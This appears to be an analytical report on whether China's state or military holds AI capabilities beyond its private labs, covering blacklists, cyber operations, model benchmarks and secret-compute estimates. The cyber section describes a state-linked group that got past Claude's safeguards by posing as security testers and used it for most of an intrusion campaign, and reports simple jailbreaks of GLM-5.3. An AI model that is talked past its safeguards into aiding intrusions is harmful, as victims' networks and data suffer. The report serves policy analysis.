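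The public grounds for listing Alibaba include little about AI. The Pentagon asserts that Alibaba is affiliated with SASAC and that it contributes to the defense industry through an affiliation with the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, according to *Alibaba sues the US Defense Department* (Tang, 2026, Associated Press). Alibaba replied in its lawsuit that it has an independent board, no military license and no relationship with SASAC. It said that it has to comply with the ministry's rules, as does every company in China, including American ones, and argued that being regulated by the ministry does not make it an affiliate.

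Alibaba's objection has some merit, at least on the public evidence. The ministry runs the Seven Sons universities and has important defense responsibilities, but it also regulates the whole telecommunications industry. A definition of affiliation that includes every company the ministry regulates would cover nearly all Chinese technology firms, so it wouldn't help identify which ones give the PLA something it couldn't download. Baidu also said there was no basis for its listing, and news accounts don't seem to give a specific reason for including the company.

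The courts have so far decided only parts of these disputes. On October 26, a federal judge barred the government from denying Pentagon contracts to companies because they do business with Alibaba's lobbyists (Baptista and Chen, 2026, *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*). The ruling left Alibaba on the list. In August, the biotechnology company WuXi AppTec won a preliminary injunction that blocked its listing. An appeals court also found merit in the drone maker DJI's argument that unclassified records didn't support the Pentagon's conclusion about DJI's role in the defense industry. The Pentagon may have stronger classified evidence, but its public evidence has been weak in at least some cases.

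In the most serious allegation against Alibaba, a White House memo that the Financial Times reported on in November 2025 cites top-secret intelligence to claim that the company gives the PLA AI services as well as customers' IP addresses, payment records and Wi-Fi information. According to Asia Times, Alibaba called the claims a malicious public relations effort to damage relations between China and the United States. If the memo is right, the PLA has a kind of lead in access to customer data, because no rival company or foreign military could download it. But no one has published the underlying intelligence, so outsiders can't judge how strong it is.

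The allegations against DeepSeek are similarly hard to check. In December 2025, congressional Republicans asked the Pentagon to list DeepSeek and sixteen other companies, according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026). The committee's leaders have also warned Airbnb that companies using Chinese models import "an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". The models' censorship on political topics gives that claim some support, but it is much less convincing as a description of how the companies decide what to build.

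### Arms of the state, or competitors

China's private AI companies compete fiercely, whereas one would expect them to divide up the work and share their results if the state were directing them. They have also financed one another more than any central plan would require. Tencent has invested in all five of the start-ups that WireScreen examined, and Alibaba in three, though both sell rival models. Alibaba is also the largest outside shareholder of MiniMax, with 12.6 percent. A larger competitor may influence some of these start-ups more than the government does.

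The registry suggests the same thing. Qian found that private companies have dominated the filings since 2023, while state-owned companies and public laboratories have mostly built infrastructure and specialized applications. Two state-owned carriers, China Mobile and China Telecom, had three and five models in the data. Five provinces account for more than 80 percent of the activity, and their local governments use subsidies to compete for companies. Some firms may file a model mainly to collect a subsidy, so this competition probably wastes money. But it is also hard to reconcile with close direction from Beijing.

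The filings aren't a fair sample of everything the state does because they exclude military models by design, and the number of filings doesn't measure quality. Cheng and Lim, who describe the relationship as collaborative, acknowledge that public documents don't show every channel of state influence. Their evidence is strongest on ordinary business, such as a founder deciding what to train or a city offering a subsidy, and much weaker on what would happen if the Central Military Commission badly wanted something.

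China's private AI companies compete with one another even though the state has power over them all. DeepSeek can usually ignore the government's preferences, but it can't refuse an important request. Companies elsewhere also face legal demands, but a Chinese company is less likely to win in court, and its founder can't safely take the dispute to the press. The companies are private in that their founders choose the research and compete for customers and staff, which helps explain why their models are good. They have much less freedom to withhold a finished model from the state.

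### Obtaining a model instead of building one

This makes a separate state program less attractive. Training a rival to Kimi K3 would tie up a large cluster for months, but the state might be able to get an unreleased Moonshot model just by asking the company for a copy. The state would mainly have reason to build its own model if it wanted abilities that no company would develop, or if it distrusted the companies' staff and foreign investors. Neither reason requires a model that is better than the companies' at everything.

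An arrangement like this could give the state early access to a model, but its lead over the public would probably be only some months, and the company that built the model would have had it even earlier. The copy would also become outdated quickly, so the PLA would need new versions several times a year, along with engineers who could run and adapt them. That would take lasting cooperation from more than one company, and no public evidence shows that the PLA has it. The reported visits to Zhipu by people linked to a military cyber unit may have been part of such an arrangement, but they may also have been ordinary sales meetings.

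The government would also harm its own interests by using its power too often. Moonshot is reportedly preparing to list in Hong Kong, and Alibaba's shares trade in New York. Proof that the PLA was taking their unreleased models would frighten foreign investors and customers and make American restrictions easier to justify. Some researchers would probably try to leave the country. If the government wants the companies to keep producing better models, it has good reason to force transfers only when the published models aren't enough.

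## AI for offensive cyber operations

Hacking is probably the field in which the Chinese state could most easily improve a company's model beyond what the company has. State hackers have targets, experience and a supply of secret software flaws, and they can download Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models for free. Yet in the best-documented case of Chinese state-linked hackers relying on AI, they used an American model, Anthropic's Claude.

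### Who does the hacking

The PLA's Cyberspace Force inherited its hackers from the Strategic Support Force. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report by the US congressional commission USCC, says the PLA treats network operations as one part of information warfare, along with space, electronic and psychological operations. The Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's civilian spy agency, steals secrets abroad and hunts for foreign spies at home. Much of its hacking goes through provincial departments.

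The MSS and the PLA both rely on contractors. A leak in 2024 exposed i-Soon, a Shanghai company that sold hacking services to the MSS, the police and the PLA. In November 2025, a larger leak exposed more than 12,000 internal files from the security company KnownSec. Using these files and purchasing records, WireScreen found that a KnownSec subsidiary had won dozens of contracts with PLA cyber units, including the Cyberspace Force. Companies affiliated with Tencent own almost 20 percent of KnownSec, so the state and private sectors overlap here too.

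These bodies have resources that AI companies mostly lack. They know of zero-days, which are software flaws that the software's makers haven't discovered and that have no fix. They have records of past intrusions, which could include what worked, what failed and how the victims' security staff reacted. Their operators can check a model's work and take over when it gets stuck. They also have targets, and are already inside some of their networks.

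The records may be less useful than they seem. Jamestown Foundation's *The Cyberspace Force* describes how the Strategic Support Force split up the navy's signals-intelligence bureaus to match new regional commands. One bureau's headquarters in Beijing ended up in a different command from most of its former units. Records kept through reorganizations like this are probably scattered and inconsistent, and someone would have to clean them up before training a model on them.

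### The 2021 rule on reporting flaws

Chinese law gives the state a steady supply of newly discovered security flaws. Since September 2021, a company that learns of a flaw in one of its products has had to report it to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, often before it can write a fix. Researchers who find a flaw may not give unpublished details to any foreign organization except the product's maker. The rule also encourages researchers to report flaws to several state databases, one of which belongs to an evaluation center that the Ministry of State Security runs.

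In late 2021, an Alibaba engineer found a severe flaw in Log4j, a free program that a huge number of websites used, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j. The ministry suspended a partnership with Alibaba's cloud business for six months because the company hadn't also promptly told the government.

The rule is officially meant to get flaws fixed faster, and it may do that. But Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found in a 2023 study for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, that the ministry's reports reach organizations that work with the MSS and the PLA. Microsoft suggested in 2022 that the rule had probably helped Chinese state hackers use more zero-days. It's hard to prove this for any particular attack, since the hackers could have found the flaw themselves.

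The rule probably gives the state a head start more often than a permanent stockpile of flaws. If a company fixes a flaw two weeks after reporting it, hackers have two weeks to use it, and somewhat longer against victims who are slow to update. A flaw that the MSS found itself and kept secret could stay usable for years.

### How good Chinese models are at hacking

In September 2026 the US government's testers at CAISI judged Zhipu's GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks. ExploitBench, one of the best measures of these skills, uses 41 real flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. A model gets a flawed version of that software and the official fix, and its score depends on how much control it gains over the software.

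| Model | Developer | ExploitBench score (%) | Source of score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Zhipu | 21.4 | CAISI |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 38.1 | CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 40.7 | CAISI |
| GLM-5.3 | Zhipu | 54.4 | Zhipu |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 57.2 | CAISI |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 78.0 | Zhipu |

CAISI's scores are from its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), and Baptista and Chen reported Zhipu's scores. CAISI wrote its own version of the test, so small differences between the two sets of scores mean little. But the jump from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 seems real. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attacks, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

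GLM-5.3 is better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of reasoning about flaws in real software, against 83.8 percent for Mythos 5, according to ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026). But in a timed test that Zhipu reported, GLM-5.3 completed 105 attack-development tasks in two hours, while Mythos 5 completed 181. Over the next four hours, GLM-5.3 completed 25 more and Mythos 5 completed 66 more, so GLM-5.3 fell further behind as the easier tasks ran out.

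Longer attacks are harder still. The security research firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a serious drawback in a covert operation.

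Estimates of the overall gap in cyber capability are close to those for AI in general. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, put GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro four to seven months behind the best closed models, down from a gap of six to ten months for most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 on Epoch AI's cyber index. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was "significantly below" the newest American models in the joint British and American tests.

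The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China argued that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind in cybersecurity. They cited GLM-5.3, which could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had announced only five months earlier. The scores in the table support that comparison for this one skill, but they don't overturn Barry's estimate, which covers a wider range of tasks.

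### What secret flaws could add to a modest model

An operator who already knows about a flaw can give a model the details, so the model doesn't have to search for it. In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) gave GLM-5.3 security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users. The model used them to produce working attacks on six releases of the browser, at about $1,000 each. A flaw report in a government database could be as helpful as a published fix, and the victims would have no fix to install.

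A modest model given a report of an undisclosed software flaw could succeed where a much better model without the report would fail, but a company with the same report could do the same.

Flaws can also serve as training exercises, because a program can check whether an attack worked. Zhipu writes in *GLM-5.3*, its page for the model, that GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that all of its gains come from later training. It also writes that the model's cyber skills grew faster than it expected, though Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Zhipu had trained the model specifically to find and exploit flaws. Either way, a state laboratory could train the free weights further on such exercises.

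Secret flaws probably wouldn't add much to that training, because software makers and researchers already publish tens of thousands of flaws a year, more than enough for exercises. Records of real intrusions might help more, because they cover what Chinese models are bad at. In the British institute's simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh of 32 steps and then stalled. That network had no defenders, whereas the MSS and the PLA have years of experience with real defenders. No public evidence shows that either has trained a model on its intrusion records.

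The state's advantage in knowledge of software flaws may also be shrinking. Zhipu reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, some of them about 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Zhipu worked on these with Chinese security companies such as Qi An Xin and Venustech, so it and its partners now know of many flaws themselves. No one has reported whether they shared any of them with the state databases.

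American companies are also using AI to find flaws. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), published by Anthropic, reported that defenders with early access to Mythos Preview had found more than 10,000. Spy agencies presumably already knew about some of these flaws, and each one loses most of its value to an attacker once people install the fix.

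### A training range and visits to Zhipu

The two House committees reported in November 2026 that a PLA procurement notice of July 10, 2026 named DeepSeek for a cyber range, a closed network on which personnel practice attacking and defending computers. The PLA wanted the model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", IANS reported.

This is good evidence that a military unit wanted a company's model for practicing attacks, and it's more directly about hacking than the notices for translation and office work. But the committees identified no live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek, and it's unclear whether a contractor ever delivered the model.

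DeepSeek was also an odd choice. In the British institute's tests that month, GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model at hacking. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse on the simulated company network than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an American model released seven months earlier that wasn't among the best at hacking even then. The unit may have written its request before GLM-5.2 came out in June, or may have had other software that already worked with DeepSeek. A training range also doesn't necessarily need the best available attacker. But a unit with access to a much better state-built hacking model would have had little reason to ask for DeepSeek.

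The other finding concerns visits to Zhipu's Beijing headquarters by people linked to a PLA cyber unit. The committees identified the unit as the 1st Bureau of the Cyberspace Force, whose work they understand to include intercepting signals, cyber espionage and electronic warfare. They had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. In American intelligence reports, that phrase normally means the information is plausible and comes from a credible source, but there isn't enough of it, or enough confirmation, for a firmer judgment.

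There is no account of what the visitors discussed with Zhipu, so they may have been buying a product, asking for a version of GLM without safeguards, or reporting flaws. Their August visit fell in the month Zhipu announced GLM-5.3. Zhipu held back the weights for about two weeks for security checks, so early access would have put the bureau about that far ahead of everyone else. Help from Zhipu's engineers would be much more useful, but the committees reported no evidence of early access or engineering help.

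### Which models state-linked hackers have used

The best-known case is a spying campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and made public that November. Anthropic was highly confident that a Chinese state-sponsored group was behind it. The group used Claude against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. It got around Claude's safeguards partly by pretending to do legitimate security testing. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack.

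Claude also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained passwords that didn't work. The group mostly used ordinary, publicly available hacking tools, so its main achievement was getting an AI to operate them quickly. Anthropic released few technical details, which made it hard for outsiders to check who the attackers were or how much Claude had done by itself.

Other American companies have reported less dramatic uses. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft described two Chinese state-affiliated groups that used OpenAI's models for research, translation and help with code. In October 2025 OpenAI banned Chinese-speaking users who had asked ChatGPT for help with phishing and malware and wanted to know what more they could automate with DeepSeek. Google reported in February 2026 that a group it links to the Chinese government had used Gemini to analyze security flaws and plan tests against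 American targets.

In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions. According to public reports that the House committees cite, the attacker used a free hacking tool developed in China and powered by a DeepSeek model. Anyone can download the tool and the model, so their use is weak evidence about who the attacker was or whether the Chinese state was involved.

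These reports don't show which models Chinese hackers prefer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google can see what customers do on their own services, but nobody can see what a PLA unit does with a copy of GLM on its own servers. Chinese developers don't seem to publish similar reports about their own government's hackers. Even if nine out of ten operations used Chinese models, most of the public cases would still involve American ones.

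### Why use a foreign model?

The group behind Anthropic's case probably used Claude simply because it was better. At the time, the best open-weight models were still six to ten months behind on cyber tasks.

Cost is a poor explanation, because the American models were more expensive. In the British institute's tests, one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. None of these sums would matter much to a spy agency. American prosecutors allege that i-Soon charged its government customers $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into. A small contractor might still prefer an online service, because it wouldn't have to buy and maintain its own chips.

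Deniability is a more plausible reason. A criminal or a foreign spy could also open a Claude account under a false name and use public hacking tools, so investigators would learn little from the choice of model. But using Claude meant that Anthropic could read the hackers' requests, and it later publicly blamed China. Running a private copy of an open model makes this kind of exposure much less likely.

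An agency might also want to keep its best tools out of routine operations. Spies do this with zero-days, because each use gives the victim a chance to discover the flaw. This argument is weaker for an AI model, because if the model stays on the agency's own servers, victims see only the attack and never get the weights. It would still make sense to keep such a model from contractors, because two of them, i-Soon and KnownSec, had their internal files leaked.

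However, the MSS does share tools. Recorded Future (2025) studied a Beijing research institute that it considers almost certainly affiliated with the MSS, and concluded that the ministry and its regional departments very likely develop technology and distribute it to the people who carry out operations. If the MSS had had a hacking model clearly better than Claude in 2025, at least some of its groups would probably have received it.

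The group in Anthropic's case risked exposing its activity to an American company in order to use Claude. This is fairly good evidence that the group had nothing much better available, and slight evidence that the MSS and PLA more broadly did not either. A single bureau could still have had a better model that it kept to itself. The case is also weak evidence about specialized tools, such as software that searches for flaws or sorts stolen files, because a group could use those alongside Claude.

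A similar choice today would be harder to interpret. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted organizations, so the strongest American hacking models are much harder for a Chinese operator to get than Claude was in 2025. GLM-5.3 is free, and Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude. Anthropic competes with Zhipu, so it has an interest in that comparison, but an operator with the weights can remove the safeguards anyway. Chinese state hackers therefore have good reasons to switch to Chinese companies' models, and if they disappear from American companies' reports, that won't be evidence that the state has built something better.

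## Whether a secret program could be ahead

A program that China's leaders were determined to hide would leave few traces in procurement notices or military journals, so those sources can't rule one out. It would still need chips, electricity and experienced people. China could probably find enough of all three for one large training run without outsiders being sure of it. Keeping a secret model ahead of Moonshot and DeepSeek for years would be much harder.

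### The case for a hidden lead

China has kept some of its largest computers out of public view before. It stopped entering its fastest machines in the Top500 around 2021, after American trade restrictions hit the Sunway supercomputing center in Wuxi and the computer maker Sugon, according to Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth*. The Express Tribune (2026) gives the date as 2023, perhaps because less powerful Chinese machines kept appearing for a while. Chinese researchers told Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the ranking, that they weren't allowed to submit results. One of the missing machines was Tianhe-3, built by the PLA's own university, NUDT. It was apparently one of the world's fastest computers, and outsiders learned of it mainly from scientific papers.

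Engineers began developing LineShine in 2023, according to Dongarra. Three years later, TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) introduced it as a "previously unlisted system". The analyst Addison Snell said he was surprised that China submitted it, but not by its speed. The ranking is still a poor guide to what China owns. In November China had 18 systems on it and the United States had 163, according to Xinhua's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine retains top spot in latest TOP500 ranking* (2026).

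The PLA's classified purchases are just as invisible, and the state has enough power over companies to take their chips or borrow their staff. It might also obtain a company's best unreleased model. Together these make a fairly strong case that a secret program could be ahead. A small team could take Moonshot's newest weights, train them further on classified data and automatically graded exercises, and have a better model than Moonshot's own within months.

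That would take little computing power. Suppose the further training used 10²⁵ FLOP, more than six times what the Shanghai researchers used to turn Qwen into Intern-S1-Pro. At 35 percent utilization, the 10,000 PFLOPS of Cloud Brain III already in operation could do it in about 33 days, so the state wouldn't need a hidden machine. But Moonshot, which has more practice at improving the model, would be working on it in the meantime and could easily be ahead again by its next release.

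### The Sunway experiment

The best precedent for undisclosed capacity is OceanLight, a Sunway supercomputer in Wuxi. The Next Platform worked out its size from research papers in a 2022 article, *How China Made An Exascale Supercomputer Out Of Old 14 Nanometer Tech*. In the largest known test, researchers used 107,520 of its processors, with a combined peak of 1.51 EFLOPS at 64-bit precision, enough to make it one of the fastest computers in the world. The Next Platform thought China had already been operating it for a year, along with a second machine of the same class.

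Researchers from Tsinghua, Alibaba, Zhejiang Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence used OceanLight for an AI training experiment called BaGuaLu. They spread a mixture-of-experts model with 14.5 trillion parameters over 96,000 processors, and reported that their software could in principle handle 174 trillion. They called that size "brain-scale" because the human brain has roughly as many synapses.

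The experiment was an engineering achievement. It used Chinese chips made with an old manufacturing process to run a model more than twenty times the size of DeepSeek-V3. The team reported a sustained speed of just over one EFLOPS. At that speed, the machine could have done the arithmetic for GPT-4's training in about eight months, before most people had heard of ChatGPT.

But BaGuaLu was a test of training speed, and it doesn't seem to have produced a finished model that anyone used or compared with others. As with PengCheng.Mind, the parameter count means little by itself, and parameters aren't equivalent to synapses. The participants' later work is more informative. Aquila2, which the Beijing academy released in 2023, showed no sign that the academy had learned from OceanLight how to build a much better model.

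OceanLight is also no longer very large by AI standards. At 16-bit precision, the 107,520 processors have a combined peak of about 5.9 EFLOPS, well below that of Shenzhen's city cluster. *BaGuaLu-2* (Zhai, Guo and colleagues, October 2026) describes a successor experiment with almost exactly the same peak from only 12,288 chips. The cluster sustained 2 EFLOPS, or 35 percent utilization, while training a model with just over a trillion parameters. At that rate, it could do about as much arithmetic in 120 days as GPT-4's training required.

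The paper refers to the supplier of these chips only as "our vendor". The chips' specifications match no well-known Nvidia product, so they are probably Chinese. Outsiders can therefore read in detail about a cluster large enough to train a serious model without knowing who made its chips. The "dark pool" theory is right that machines like this one and OceanLight exist. But researchers with an impressive machine like to publish, as these cases show, and a secret program would have to stop them.

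### What a large secret run would need

A team that wanted to train its own model from scratch would need far more compute. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would be about seven times Epoch's speculative estimate for Qwen3-Max and a fifth of the one for Grok 4. With that much compute, a team with good methods might beat the Chinese companies' best models.

If the run lasts 120 days, it has 10.4 million seconds. A chip rated at 800 trillion operations per second does 280 trillion useful ones at 35 percent utilization, or about 2.9 × 10²¹ over the whole run. Dividing 10²⁶ by that gives about 34,000 chips. The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

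| Assumption changed | Chips needed |
|---|---|
| None | 34,000 |
| Huawei's Ascend 910C, at 752 trillion operations per second | 37,000 |
| The chips in BaGuaLu-2, at 480 trillion | 57,000 |
| 20 percent utilization | 60,000 |
| 240 days | 17,000 |
| As much compute as Grok 4 | 172,000 |

China has enough chips for the basic version. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei aimed to make 400,000 Ascend 910B and 910C chips in 2025, and 37,000 would be about 9 percent of that. In 2024 the same run would have taken more than a third of Huawei's reported output, because Huawei made only 200,000 chips that year and the 910B is half as fast as the 910C. By Epoch AI's estimate, 34,000 chips would be just under 3 percent of all those Chinese customers owned at the end of 2025.

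Smuggled chips, which Epoch's total leaves out, could also be enough for this run. It would take about 28,000 H100s, and Epoch cites a very uncertain estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia A100s and H100s reached China in 2024 despite American export controls.

Money wouldn't be a serious obstacle. At the price Blablová and Rahman give for the 910B, enough chips would cost about $1.2 billion. That is more than the total value of all the AI contracts the PLA published in 2023 and 2024, but a small sum for the Chinese government.

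Supply is tighter than these percentages suggest, because the companies want the same chips. Huawei acknowledged in September 2026 that it couldn't keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). One likely cause is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which sits next to the processor and feeds it data fast enough to keep it busy. As of November, no Chinese manufacturer made this memory in volume, and Huawei hadn't disclosed who supplied it (Downing, 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). The government could give a secret program priority, but giving it 172,000 chips, and then more for the next model, would visibly slow the companies it was trying to beat.

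Electricity for 34,000 chips is easy to find. xAI's Colossus needed about 300 megawatts for 200,000 chips, according to Pilz and colleagues, or 1.5 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, the secret run would draw about 51 megawatts, slightly more than LineShine does. Less efficient Chinese chips might need somewhat more.

Experiments would mainly require more time rather than more chips. Over a full year, the same 34,000 chips could do about 3 × 10²⁶ operations, enough for the final run, with twice that amount left for tests and failed attempts. So a program that began with good published designs might need about a year on one cluster. By then, companies would have models a year newer than the ones it had set out to beat.

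Experienced staff are probably the scarcest input. A cluster of 34,000 chips would have about ten failures a day at the rate reported for Shenzhen's city cluster. Software can also cause failures. Zhai and colleagues found that in about 3 percent of training steps, too many tokens went to the same few of the model's experts, which could make a chip run out of memory and stop the whole run. Each restart took 284 seconds on only 512 chips, as long as sixteen normal steps. They built software to avoid this, but a new team would have to learn about many such problems, often by losing days to them.

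The report on DeepSeek-V3 lists around 200 authors. A secret program would not need all of them, and it could copy much of what they published. But few people in China have run training on tens of thousands of chips, and presumably most of these people work for companies. As of mid-2025, Huawei's publicly known training runs had used only several thousand Ascend chips.

### What outsiders might notice

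| Kind of evidence | What it could expose | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | A new building with power lines and cooling for 50 megawatts | What the chips inside are doing; a cluster in an existing data center |
| Customs data | Legal imports of Nvidia chips or high-bandwidth memory | Huawei chips, smuggled chips, or chips taken from a company |
| Job records | A state laboratory or military institute recruiting AI engineers | Officers, staff on loan, and hiring through a front company |
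| Missing authors | Well-known researchers who stop publishing and leave their employers | People who rarely published, or who keep publishing minor work |

Satellites are good at finding large construction projects, but 51 megawatts is no longer unusual. Envision's campus in Inner Mongolia is meant to grow to forty times that. LineShine's cabinets occupy only 333 square meters, less than a basketball court, so the computer itself could fit in almost any industrial building. The cooling equipment and electrical connection would be much harder to hide. An analyst who spotted them would still have to distinguish a secret laboratory from an ordinary cloud business.

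Public records miss most clusters that no one is trying to hide, so a cluster of 34,000 chips could be missing from Pilz and colleagues' dataset even if no one had hidden it.

Trade records have failed to reveal larger transfers than this. Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that Taiwan's TSMC made more than two million processor dies for Huawei's Ascend chips after export controls should have prevented it. The orders apparently came from shell companies. The scheme was discovered when someone took apart Huawei's chips and found dies matching those TSMC had officially made for another firm.

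A secret program would find it harder to hide its people than its chips. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. A similar silence would be weaker evidence of a secret AI program today, because company researchers also stop publishing when their work becomes commercially valuable. Still, if thirty senior engineers left DeepSeek and Moonshot within a few months and didn't join a competitor, their former colleagues would know, and recruiters would probably hear about it.

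The most discreet arrangement would avoid these traces by leaving the engineers where they are. Moonshot's staff could train a special version of their model on Moonshot's own cluster and give it only to the PLA, and the power use would look like normal business. The PLA would then have access to a model that Moonshot's other customers lacked, but the state would not have more capable AI than Moonshot itself.

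### Limits of outside research

Outsiders can see less of the PLA than they used to. *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies* (Morris, 2026) describes rules China's internet regulator released in February 2025 that ban people from publishing undisclosed information about weapons development, exercises and military units. The PLA had already withdrawn its navy and air force newspapers from public view. *China Military Science*, one of its two most authoritative journals, also seems to be unavailable. The main text on how the PLA would fight a campaign dates from 2006, which is too early for it to be useful on AI.

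These restrictions can mislead anyone who treats missing publications as evidence of a secret program. If Chinese military papers on language models became rarer after early 2025, the cause could be a new classified program or the new rules. Because papers usually take time to publish, the effect of the rules may only be starting to show.

Even intelligence agencies with much better sources can be surprised. Morris cites a Chinese missile that circled the globe before coming down on its target, which the Financial Times reported in October 2021. American officials hadn't expected such advanced technology. Sensors can detect a missile test, but a laboratory can test a language model inside one building, so a model could stay hidden longer than a missile of comparable importance.

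It doesn't follow that secret Chinese systems are usually better than outsiders think. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026) argues that research on the PLA focuses overwhelmingly on its strengths. It draws on interviews with military personnel from the United States, Japan, Taiwan and elsewhere who had dealt with the PLA directly, and finds serious weaknesses, including in hunting submarines, where better sonar software would be useful. It also lists falsified evaluations and training certificates among the effects of corruption. A secret AI program would be especially prone to falsified evaluations because it would have no customers or outside testers to contradict them. Its directors could therefore wrongly believe they were ahead of DeepSeek.

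### What American officials have concluded

In their March 2025 annual threat assessment, US intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030. They also thought the PLA probably planned to use language models for deception and for attacks on computer networks. In its December 2025 report on China's military, the Pentagon credited commercial and academic developers with narrowing the gap between Chinese and American language models.

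Official findings from late 2026 also focus on companies and on what the PLA can get from outside sources. None of the main documents (the agencies' advisory on distillation, the House committees' report and the congressional commission's findings on Nvidia chips) is known to describe a state-built general-purpose model more capable than the companies' models.

The agencies could know of such a model and keep it classified to protect a source. But officials who want tighter export controls would have a strong reason to mention it, and the White House memo about Alibaba cited top-secret intelligence for a much less dramatic claim. Morris also expects the US government to assume the worst about China when it has little information, so officials would be more likely to exaggerate a hidden program than to overlook hints of one. The officials' public silence is therefore modest evidence against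 a hidden lead.

### How much the silence counts

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh this kind of evidence. It starts with the odds of a claim before the evidence and adjusts them by how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than the other:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if there is a hidden lead) / P(evidence if there is none)

Suppose the probability of a hidden lead is 10 percent, or odds of 1 to 9, before considering the dozens of procurement notices that name DeepSeek. If such notices are four times as likely without a hidden lead as with one, the odds fall to 1 to 36, or about 3 percent. If they are only 1.5 times as likely, the odds fall to 1 to 13.5, or about 7 percent. These numbers are illustrative, since no one has measured how often such secret programs exist or how armies with secret models write their notices.

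The choice between a factor of 4 and a factor of 1.5 depends mainly on how widely the PLA would share a better model. Suppose the chance of seeing these notices is 90 percent if the PLA has nothing better, and 10 percent if it has a better model and gives it to ordinary units. If it keeps a better model to a small group, ordinary units still need DeepSeek, so the chance is again 90 percent. Under these assumptions, a factor of 4 requires an 84 percent chance that the PLA would share its model with ordinary units, while a factor of 1.5 requires about 38 percent.

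A valuable secret program would probably limit its model to a few people at first, so the lower factor seems more reasonable for a new model. The longer the program ran, the stranger it would be if no ordinary unit benefited from it. The notices are therefore better evidence against a lead that began in 2023 than against one that began this summer.

More notices of the same kind add little evidence. If one unit doesn't know about a secret model, the others probably don't either, so the tenth notice is nearly certain to look like the first. Applying the factor of 1.5 once for each of ten notices would wrongly lower the probability to 0.2 percent. The military papers that rely on GPT-3.5 have the same weakness. Chinese state-linked hackers' use of Claude is somewhat more independent evidence, because they needed a capable model for real operations and took a risk to get one.

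The starting odds matter more than the notices. Someone who started at even odds would still be at 40 percent after applying the factor of 1.5. A starting estimate of 10 percent is probably too high for a state-trained model that beats every company's best across most tasks, since the state would need scarce chips and staff and would have to repeat the effort every few months. But 10 percent may well be too low for a company's unreleased model with some classified training added, which a few dozen people could make on a machine the state already has.
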